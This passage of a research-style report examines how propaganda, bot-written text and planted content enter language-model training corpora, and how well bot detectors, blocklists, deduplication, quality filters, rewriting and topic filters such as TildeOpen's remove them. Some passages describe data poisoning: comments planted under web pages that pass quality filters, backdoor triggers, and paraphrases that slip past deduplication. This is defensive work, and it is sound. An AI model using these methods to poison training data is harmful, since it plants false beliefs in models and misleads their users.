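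Shortcuts like these fail on other data. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. The result was between 0.52 and 0.57 in six of ten cases. The three best results, from 0.77 to 0.84, were on datasets that share accounts with the others or come from researchers who used similar methods. The forests used at most four features, such as the numbers of followers and tweets, so a full detector might generalise somewhat better.

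Even if every account in cresci-2017 were labeled correctly, the dataset would still mainly teach a detector to tell one collection of accounts from another. Some labels are probably wrong, however. People often label an account by looking at it, and Hays and colleagues cite research showing that people are quicker to suspect a bot when they disagree with what an account says. A filter trained on such labels could remove more posts from one political side than from the other.

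Web corpora contain forums, languages and years that none of these datasets cover. The results on left-out datasets are therefore a better guide than the 98% figure to how a detector would perform on a web corpus.

### People and detectors against adaptive bots

Newer bots can change their behaviour while they operate. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a five-day experiment on a social network built for research. The experiment included 225 human participants, 86 of whom were active, and 80 adaptive bots. They compared the participants' reports of suspected bots with the results from several detectors trained on older public datasets and from language models given only a prompt and a few examples.

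One detector flagged every account and had a precision of 0.51. When a detector flags everything, its precision equals the share of bots, so about half of the accounts in its test must have been bots. The participants' results are consistent with a test on the 80 bots and the 86 active people, which would also be about half bots. The last column of the table uses the formula above to estimate precision if 15% of accounts were bots.

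| Method | Recall | Precision in the test | Precision with 15% bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' combined reports | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| BotBuster, trained on TwiBot-2020 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Random forest, trained on TwiBot-2020 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Random forest, trained on a 2011 dataset | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Mistral 24B, prompted | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

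Flagging accounts at random would give a precision of 0.15 in the last column. BotBuster was the only detector that did better, and only slightly. The participants did best, but their result is inflated because La Gatta and colleagues gave more weight to reports from people who had been right more often, which requires knowing the correct answers. With equal weights, the precision in the test was 0.58 instead of 0.67.

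People and detectors hardly agreed on which accounts were bots. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was below 0.1 between the participants and each detector. Combining human and detector judgements helped, but only after the researchers retrained the detectors on labelled accounts from the same experiment. Retraining alone raised Llama's F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either one is low, from 0.48 to 0.75. But developers can retrain a detector this way only for campaigns that somebody has already exposed, because they need labelled examples.

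### Accounts run by language models

Detectors can also look for signs that a language model wrote the posts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages and trained detectors to tell the imitations from the real posts. These detectors use only the text, so they are closer than Botometer to what a developer could run on a corpus.

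The best detector had an AUC of 0.97 on single messages of the kind it had trained on. On Fox8-23, a collection of real Twitter accounts that includes bots run by language models, no detector in the study had an AUC above 0.72 on single messages. Averaging scores across all of an account's messages raised the best result to 0.99, and 20 messages were enough for about 0.97. A single tweet is weak evidence, but errors on different tweets partly cancel out when the tweets are known to come from the same account and their scores are averaged.

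The 0.99 probably overstates how well detection works today. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that the bots in Fox8-23 had openly revealed themselves as bots, and that their posts predate current models. In the researchers' own data, imitations from the larger of the two models were also harder to detect.

Another weakness of Fox8-23, which matters more for detectors trained on it, is that its human accounts come from four older datasets. A detector trained on one part of Fox8-23 and tested on another could therefore do well by separating the old collections from the new one, much as the earthquake question did. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 98.5% and 97.5% on two datasets of bots run by language models. One is Fox8-23, and the other comes from a simulation.

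A harder test is to run a detector on datasets it wasn't trained on. Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, trained a detector on 13 older datasets and penalised it for relying on features that reveal which dataset an account came from. It classified 81.6% of accounts correctly on two later datasets combined. DeepSeek-V3.2, given only a prompt, classified 60% correctly, and GPT-5.4-nano classified 47% correctly.

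The detector's accuracy was 96.4% on Fox8-23 and 79.8% on TwiBot-2020. Fox8-23 may not be a clean test, because three of the four sources of its human accounts are also among the 13 training datasets. Unless Qiao and colleagues removed the overlap, the detector was trained on some of the accounts it was tested on. The TwiBot-2020 figure is more informative, and it is slightly lower than the 82% that the question about verification gets on the same dataset. Hays and colleagues chose that question using TwiBot-2020 data, which gives it an advantage, but the comparison shows that even a good recent method can fall well short of 98%.

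### Looking for groups instead of accounts

Some researchers look for accounts that act together, whether or not software runs them. This approach is closer to the definition of coordinated inauthentic content, and it can reveal a troll farm in which people write every post. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) argues that a campaign's impact comes from its members' joint activity, and that unusual consistency within a group can expose the campaign.

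A typical method links accounts that share the same web address, hashtag or post at nearly the same time, and then searches for tightly connected clusters. The difficulty is that independent people also react to the same news within minutes. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, therefore calculate a p-value for each pair of accounts, which is the probability that two independent accounts would act at least as close together in time. They turn it into the score

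$$Y = -\ln p - 1,$$

which averages 0 for independent pairs. A pair with a p-value of 0.01 scores 3.6.

Whether a group stands out depends on its size and on the size of the crowd around it. For a fairly small group of $k$ accounts among $n$, a fast standard test detects that a group exists if the average score of its pairs is above roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{k-1}.$$

To be detectable, a group of 101 accounts needs an average score of 1 in a discussion with 10,000 participants and 10 among a million accounts. In the 26 known campaigns that Iannucci and colleagues studied, the average score for reposting the same posts was about 3.4 under one definition of chance. This test could therefore detect a campaign easily within a single discussion but miss it in a search of a whole platform. Identifying the group's members is at least as hard as detecting the group.

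On those 26 campaigns, their method's best median F1 score was 0.62, for accounts that reposted the same posts, while no earlier method had exceeded 0.39. Across all seven types of action, including replies and hashtags, its median was 0.40. The researchers had given the method the number of accounts to look for, which an investigator would not normally know.

Almost every network contained a cluster denser than chance would predict, but in some networks that cluster was not the campaign. When the researchers combined all seven types of action, the median precision of the groups they found was between 0.04 and 0.22, depending on how they defined chance. Most of the accounts in these groups belonged to ordinary users whom the dataset's makers had included for comparison. A dense cluster is therefore weak evidence of a campaign unless something else, such as shared ownership, supports it.

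Detectors found the campaigns best when they used the simplest definitions of chance, under which even ordinary daily rhythms count as suspicious. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the labelled accounts are easy to separate from the comparison accounts by timing alone because of how the dataset's makers chose them. If so, group detection has the same weakness that Hays and colleagues found in tests on single accounts.

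### Applying a detector to training text

Most of the signals that detectors use are missing from a finished corpus. Botometer needs profiles, timestamps and connections, and group detection needs the author and time of each post. If a corpus stores each comment separately, as Dolma does with Reddit, and doesn't record who wrote it, a text detector can only classify comments one at a time. In the Twitter test, classifying posts one at a time gave an AUC of about 0.7 instead of 0.99.

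Longer text makes detection a little easier. The best detector from Trokhymovych and colleagues had an AUC of 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on those above 150, and all of Dolma's Reddit comments have at least 500 characters. But those comments date from before April 2023, when few bots can have used language models, so a detector of AI writing would probably miss most of the bots among them.

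Developers have a better chance of detecting bots before they convert posts to plain text. BotometerLite, a simpler version of Botometer, uses only the profile information that Twitter attached to each tweet, so it can score old tweets without fetching anything else. It works only if the posts came from an archive or platform with that information attached, and Yang and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate on some types of bot.

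Detectors also flag harmless bots, which further lowers the share of flagged accounts that are deceptive. Botometer's training data even includes 698 bots that openly declare themselves, according to Yang and colleagues. On the platform with 15% bots in the first table, the detector flags 3 million bots and 2.1 million people. If a fifth of the bots belong to deceptive campaigns and the detector flags them as often as the others, only 0.6 million of the 5.1 million flagged accounts, or 12%, are deceptive bots. The filter would also leave 2.4 million deceptive bots in the data, along with nearly all the troll accounts that people run by hand.

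Filtering with bot detectors would remove more human writing in some languages than in others. Botometer wrongly flagged about 5.6% of German politicians, more than twice its rate for all the humans in the study. The best text detector from Trokhymovych and colleagues had an AUC of 0.73 in Chinese and at least 0.93 in each of the other 16 languages. To catch the same share of AI-written posts in Chinese as in English, a developer would probably have to delete far more human writing in Chinese.

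People have the same difficulty, so checking by hand may not correct it. In the experiment with adaptive bots, native English speakers scored an F1 of 0.52 and non-native speakers 0.15. The groups were small, and La Gatta and colleagues suggest that knowledge of American politics may explain more of the difference than language does.

Counting wrongly flagged accounts probably overstates how much human text a filter would delete, though. Many of the politicians whom Botometer mistook for bots had hardly tweeted, so removing their accounts would delete little text. A detector that wrongly flags prolific human users would delete much more human text at the same false positive rate.

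### Published estimates of bot prevalence

Many estimates of how common bots are simply report the share of accounts that a detector flags. In the terms used above, this share is

$$q = r\pi + f(1-\pi),$$

which includes the wrongly flagged humans and leaves out the missed bots. With the recall and false positive rate from the first test by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, a platform with 15% bots would have 5.1% of its accounts flagged, and one with 5% bots would have 3.3%. A platform without any bots would still have 2.5%.

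Researchers who know both rates can recover the true share from

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f},$$

but a small error in $f$ changes the answer a great deal. If 5.1% of accounts are flagged and recall is 0.2, a false positive rate of 1.5% implies that 19% of accounts are bots, and a rate of 3.5% implies 10%. Both rates also vary with the language and with how active the users are, so a researcher would have to measure them again for each new set of accounts.

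A study by Keller and Klinger, which Rauchfleisch and Kaiser discuss, used the 0.76 threshold and estimated that 9.9% of German parties' Twitter followers were bots. False positives could account for about half of that figure if Botometer flagged human followers as often as it flagged German politicians, and for all of it if Botometer flagged 9.9% of human followers. The higher rate is more plausible than it may seem because many followers rarely post, and Botometer struggles with inactive accounts.

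A lower threshold produced a much higher estimate in an April 2018 Pew Research Center report, which attributed about two-thirds of the tweets in its sample to automated accounts. All of the tweets linked to popular websites. Pew counted accounts with a Botometer score above 0.43 as bots because a threshold near that value worked best on 206 hand-classified accounts. The best threshold for so few accounts can easily differ from the best one for a large sample, and it depends on how many of the 206 were bots.

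This estimate also counts tweets, while the German one counts accounts. A small number of very active accounts could have posted most of the links. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still cite a range of 9–15% for the share of active Twitter accounts that are bots, but the upper end comes from an early version of Botometer. Even if the range were right, it counts accounts, so it would not measure how much of the text on Twitter was written by bots, let alone how much of a corpus came from deceptive ones.

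## What filtering a whole corpus can remove, and at what cost

An assembled corpus contains the text of each document and usually its web address, but most of the account data that bot detectors need is gone. A filter that uses the text and address has to run over billions of documents, so even one cent per document is too expensive. At that price, filtering ten billion documents would cost $100 million.

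Even a filter with a low error rate can also remove many documents that aren't propaganda. Suppose that a billion documents include 100,000 pieces of propaganda, or 0.01%, and that a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It removes 90,000 pieces of propaganda and about 10 million other documents, so less than 1% of what it deletes is propaganda. Bot detectors have the same base-rate problem, but it may matter less here because 10 million documents are only 1% of the corpus. Losing them would barely affect a model's performance if the losses were spread evenly.

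They probably wouldn't be. A propaganda filter is most likely to make mistakes on honest text about the same wars and politicians. If $n_F$ false and $n_T$ honest documents discuss a subject, filtering changes their ratio to

$$\frac{n_F'}{n_T'} = \frac{n_F}{n_T} \times \frac{1-r}{1-f_s},$$

where $r$ is the filter's recall and $f_s$ is the share of honest documents on that subject that it deletes. If all 10 million mistakes fell on 20 million honest documents about one war, $f_s$ would be 0.5, and the ratio would fall by a factor of five instead of ten. If $f_s$ were 0.9, the ratio would not change at all. In the training experiments, the balance between competing claims mattered more than their share of the whole corpus, so a filter's error rate on the disputed subject is more informative than its overall error rate.

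A developer can reduce the losses by running a second filter on the documents the first one flags and deleting only what both flag. If the second filter had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the two together would delete 81,000 targets and only 100,000 other documents. Real filters tend to make mistakes on the same documents, so the improvement would be smaller.

### Blocking domains

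A domain blocklist filters pages by web address alone, so it takes almost no compute, and a carefully checked list deletes few legitimate pages. One entry would remove all of the roughly 40,000 pages in Common Crawl from the English-language Pravda site. DFRLab recommends this kind of auditing and filtering, especially for smaller developers who rely on public crawls. To block openly state-owned outlets, a developer could start with the addresses that Li and colleagues collected, each labeled with one of seven levels of state control.

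Covert networks such as CopyCop keep adding domains. But a developer has an advantage over a search engine, which has to block a site while its articles are fresh. Much of a training corpus is months or years old, so the developer can apply the newest blocklist to old crawls. If investigators expose a site in 2026, the developer can still delete it from a 2024 crawl, though this doesn't help models that have already trained on it.

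Republished text is a bigger problem. Blocking every known government and news site would still leave 88% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state-coordinated media.

A blocklist can also be too broad. One that blocks addresses containing "pravda" will delete ordinary Slavic newspapers. Zhang and colleagues found an ordinary news page with gambling spam at the top and bottom. With a page like that, the developer must either lose the news or keep the spam.

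### Removing copies

Deduplication compares documents with one another, so it doesn't require anyone to identify a campaign first. It also saves training time, which makes it the easiest defence to justify.

The success of deduplication depends on how much rewording it tolerates. The Latvian company Tilde filtered the data for its multilingual model, TildeOpen, with a program called Onion, which marks a paragraph as a duplicate when more than half of its five-word sequences have appeared before. It drops a document when more than half of its paragraphs are duplicates. Changing one word alters all five sequences that contain it, so a network that changed every ninth word of an article would leave only four in nine sequences intact, and the copy would pass the filter. A language model can make such changes cheaply.

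Onion was also too slow for the largest languages. Tilde's developers ran it on French and German one source at a time. They did not run it on English, relying on the deduplication already done by the makers of their source datasets. Translated copies of the same text also remained in the data. When the developers tested what the finished model had memorized, one of the closest matches was a long Estonian medical text. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, it occurred three times in the Estonian data and twice in a collection of parallel translations, and versions in other languages were also present.

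Repeated crawling produces further copies, and FineWeb removed duplicates only within each crawl. Removing duplicates across crawls as well would halve the number of state media pages that Li and colleagues found, but it would also remove repeats of everything else, so state media's share of the corpus might not fall.

Deduplication that compares whole documents does not remove comments inserted into them. When Graf and colleagues added a deduplication step to their simulation, just as many inserted comments survived, presumably because each was on a different page. Comparing paragraphs could catch a comment pasted on thousands of pages, but not thousands of paraphrases of it.

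### Quality filters and rewriting

Quality classifiers score how a page is written and don't check whether it is true. In one simulation by Graf and colleagues, a page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the minimum for its topic. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise such comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed the filters, but this did not significantly increase survival. An attacker therefore gains little from studying the filters, probably because the rest of the page mostly determines whether it passes.

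These filters discard a lot of text. DCLM-Baseline, an open corpus, keeps only 2.1% of the tokens in the crawl it starts from, according to Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They tested whether such filtering is necessary by training models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted held-out text better when trained on the unfiltered sample. In some runs, large models even benefited from added documents whose words were in random order.

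Small models and short training runs still did better with filters. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole 240-trillion-token crawl would start to give better results than training on one standard filtered version at about $10^{30}$ computing operations, some 2,000 times the amount they cite for the largest training runs. If developers loosen their filters as computing power grows, more of the short items and spam that those filters now happen to remove will enter the training data.

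Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false text. They expect a model to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads that claim often enough. To see how common such text is, they searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. Documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. This is reassuring about astronomy and genetics, but it is weak evidence about wars and elections, because nobody runs large campaigns to mislead people about those exam questions.

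Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in better prose. Graf and colleagues tested whether this would remove planted text. They inserted several types of such text into pages that had passed all the filters, split the pages into paragraphs of up to 225 words, and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages tested | Still present after rewriting |
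|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| The trigger in a harmful exchange | 300 | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer in the same exchange | 300 | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed about 99% of the gibberish but left almost two-thirds of the preference claims, as expected from a good paraphrase, which keeps the meaning and drops the noise. Rewriting is therefore a useful defence against the backdoors in Souly's experiments but a poor one against propaganda. It could even help a propaganda campaign, because it replaces clumsy machine translation with the style of an encyclopedia and so removes a clue that a later filter could have used. It also takes far more compute than scoring a page, since the model has to generate the whole text again.

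### Classifiers for a topic or narrative

The best evidence on removing a particular subject comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. A keyword list cleared the roughly 92% of documents that contained too few suspicious terms, and a small classifier examined the rest. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training did, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. At that speed, filtering the roughly 8 trillion tokens left after deduplication for Olmo 3 would take about three weeks.

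The models trained on filtered data learned little about the removed topics. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, even in the strictest version, which skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the keyword list flagged (8.42% of the pretraining documents).

Propaganda is harder to filter than dangerous virology, which has its own technical vocabulary. Most users will hardly notice if removing dangerous virology also removes some harmless virology knowledge from a model. By contrast, a false report about a battle contains the same names and places as a true one, and a fact-check quotes the claim it debunks. A classifier for a narrative has to identify what a document asserts, so many of its errors will probably be on honest text that contradicts the falsehood.

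O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. If they are right, a filter might remove an invented phone call between two leaders, which is a precise claim from a few sources. It would be less likely to remove a warmer tone towards a government, which is more like a tendency and, in Chinese, could come from millions of pages.

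Developers can filter individual tokens instead of deleting whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They trained a classifier to mark tokens as medical, then either excluded those tokens from the training loss or replaced them with a placeholder. For the same reduction in medical ability, this damaged biology less than deleting documents did. With the placeholder method, their largest model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document deletion, it was only as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

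With token-level filtering, a developer could mask spam around a news article, or a planted comment under it, and keep the rest of the page. But the tokens are hard to label, because no set of words marks a passage as false or its author as hiding who they are in the way that words such as "catheter" mark a passage as medical.

### How TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian propaganda

TildeOpen is the clearest example of a developer filtering state propaganda on purpose, and its developers know of no earlier one. The 30-billion-parameter model covers 34 European languages. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 78 billion of them in Russian, taken mostly from public web corpora such as CulturaX and FineWeb-2.

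In *TildeOpen LLM*, the developers first reviewed the 300 most frequent domains in each language and removed sites that appeared on public or in-house blocklists. These included outlets under EU sanctions, the Pravda network, and domains that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. The paper describes compliance with the sanctions and restrictions as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice.

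The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material, so the developers also filtered by topic. They sorted the Russian text into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They deleted every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

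The developers' main argument for filtering is that Russian law restricts what people can say. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where publicly opposing the war in Ukraine has been punishable by up to 15 years in prison since March 2022. Another law restricts what people may say about LGBT issues. Text on these subjects therefore reflects what the state permits more than what Russians think. This is a better reason for filtering than the NewsGuard audit that the developers also cite. The argument is weaker for text written before 2022 or by Russian speakers abroad, which the filter also removed.

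The clustering method groups documents by subject and doesn't detect which side they take, so it would put an exiled journalist's report on the war in the same cluster as a Kremlin commentary. In the formula above, $r$ and $f_s$ are then nearly equal, and the balance of views in the remaining Russian text hardly changes. The filter mainly reduces how much Russian text on these subjects the model is trained on, so the model has to learn about them from other languages. That could help, because the training data also included 27 billion tokens of Ukrainian and almost 400 billion of English, but what a model learns in one language carries over only partly to another. There would also be less Russian text to counter any propaganda that the clustering missed.

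TildeOpen's developers applied the topic filter only to Russian because they reasoned that text in their other languages comes from places where people can express a range of views. That assumption is too generous. Serbian is one of the languages they focused on, and state-controlled outlets supply 6.7% of the Serbian pages in Latin script and 5.1% of those in Cyrillic in FineWeb-2, according to figures from Li and colleagues.

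Nobody has measured whether the filtering worked. Training a second model without the filter for comparison would have cost too much, and the developers did no safety or bias evaluation. They acknowledge that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda, and that heavy filtering may have removed social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. The benchmarks they ran cover grammar, reading comprehension and exam knowledge, so they don't measure whether the model repeats propaganda.

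The developers explain that most bias tests are in English and concern American stereotypes, and that no suitable tests exist for many of their languages. But they could have run a narrower test, such as one in which other researchers questioned models in Russian about ten contested narratives of the war. They could also have trained two small models, one with the deleted 5% and one without. For comparison, the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained took about nine hours on four computing nodes.

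### Treating comments separately

Graf and colleagues propose several defences against planted comments but tested none of them. The simplest is to strip comments before extracting the text, or to filter them separately from the article. This would prevent the problem their simulation revealed, in which a comment passes the filter because the page around it is good. It would also remove honest discussion, which is some of the most conversational text on the web.

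A developer could instead give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This rule would affect about 23% of the pages with comments, or less than 1% of all crawled pages. A campaign could avoid it by registering accounts.

Comparing captures of a page from different crawls would show which text was added later. Genuine comments also appear after an article is published, so new text only justifies a closer look. The method cannot work on a page the crawler saved only once, and it requires matching billions of URLs across crawls. None of these measures affects articles on a campaign's own sites.

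### Labelling sources instead of deleting them

A developer can also keep doubtful text and tell the model where it came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the researchers put each document's web address in front of its text for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them.

Labelling may even save money by shortening training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score on nine tasks of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic did not reduce the number of tokens needed.

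A model trained this way could learn that certain claims are typical of RT's site without learning to assert them. The experiments measured general performance and did not test this. Users' questions normally come without a web address, so what the model asserts in response may depend heavily on the unlabelled final stage of training. A developer using this method would therefore have good reason to leave known propaganda sites out of that stage.

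Covert networks pose a further problem because their sites look like independent sources. Scrambled addresses also worked, so the addresses seem to help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A developer could therefore give every known site in the Pravda network the same label, but undiscovered sites would still be labeled as separate sources.

Down-weighting is simpler. If a developer includes each document from a doubtful source with probability $w$, the formula for competing claims becomes

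$$p = \frac{w\,n_F}{w\,n_F + n_T}.$$

Four hundred false pages against a hundred true ones would give the false claim a probability of 0.80. Down-weighting the false pages with $w = 0.1$ would lower this to 0.29. As with a blocklist, the developer has to know which sources to target, but an honest site down-weighted by mistake loses only part of its text.

A more experimental method confines unwanted knowledge to a small set of parameters, which the developer can remove before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that one training run can then produce two models, one with the knowledge and one without. For propaganda, that would give researchers a model for studying its effects. But the developer still needs a way to recognise propaganda during training.

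### Correcting the model afterwards

Post-training works on the model's answers, so the developer doesn't have to find the text that caused them. It costs far less than pretraining again, and it removed most of the planted preferences in the experiments by Graf and colleagues. However, a developer can write corrections only for falsehoods it knows about. It is most likely to miss obscure claims, where a few articles have the most influence. Corrections in English may also carry over poorly to other languages.

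Knowledge that a model never acquired is harder to restore than knowledge that later training has suppressed. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. They trained the models on medical text until they caught up with an unfiltered one. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, but the one trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering therefore had only a small advantage over unlearning in this test, although O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger one.

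This durability matters less for propaganda than for weapons. An attacker may retrain an open model to recover dangerous biological knowledge, but hardly anyone would retrain one to recover a rumour from the Pravda network, since they could put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. A perfectly filtered corpus would therefore not stop a chatbot from repeating an article it finds on the web.

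### Languages with little text

Deleting state media removes the largest share of pages in the languages where state media is most common. The table multiplies two figures from Li and colleagues: the share of a language's pages that come from state media, and the share of those state media pages that come from controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages from all state media | Pages lost by deleting controlled outlets |
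|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The same rule would delete at most 0.2% of the Chinese pages but a tenth of the small Uyghur collection, probably including some of its better-edited text. Keeping everything also has a serious drawback in Uyghur, because there is little other text to offset state media. Labelling or down-weighting the text makes more sense here than deleting it, because the model can still learn grammar and vocabulary from it.

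### Who decides what counts as propaganda

The effects of filtering by a list of state-controlled outlets depend on how the list's compilers classify each outlet. The 2025 labels that Li and colleagues used classify Al Jazeera and Voice of America as controlled. Of the 15.7 million English pages from US state media, about 9.2 million (58.3%) come from controlled outlets, compared with 8.3 million for Russia. A developer who deleted every controlled outlet from the English corpus would therefore remove more American pages than Russian ones, mainly because the database reclassified a single US agency.

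Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that censors also use the same tools. Chinese companies filter their training data and compile keywords for content that violates "core socialist values". The Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, has built a "mainstream values corpus" of text that party leaders consider safe. Pretraining filters are harder to misuse than later controls because they require access to the whole training process and enormous computing power, but they affect the model more deeply.

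TildeOpen's topic filter deleted clusters of Russian text about LGBT issues, whichever view the documents took. The filter was intended to counteract Russian law, which aims to suppress one side of that discussion, but it also removed what was left of that side.

With coordinated inauthentic content, a developer can avoid some of these judgements by blocking sites because they hide their common owner, without deciding whether their articles are true. The evidence for hidden ownership can be wrong, but outsiders can check it if the developer publishes the list of blocked sites. This approach leaves openly state-owned media in the corpus, and in some languages those outlets are the larger influence.

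### Whether models need to see bad text

A model that has never read propaganda might fail to recognise it. Earlier studies of toxic text, discussed by O'Brien and by Rathi and Radford, support this concern. Models whose training data contained less toxicity were worse at identifying toxic text and, after safety training, were sometimes easier to manipulate into producing it.

For medicine, by contrast, Rathi and Radford found that filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as an unfiltered one. They also trained models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused few others, but the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

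But the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, because both belonged to the subject removed from their training data. Recognising propaganda is more like this second task. A model trained on little text about a war could still identify questions about it, but might be unable to distinguish a Kremlin claim from an honest report.

Models can learn about propaganda from text that describes it, such as fact-checks and investigations. These often quote the false claims and link to the sites that published them, so a crude keyword or link filter will delete them along with the propaganda itself. A developer who wants a model to reject a false story should exempt fact-checks and investigations from the filter, since on an obscure subject a fact-check may be the only document that contradicts the claim.
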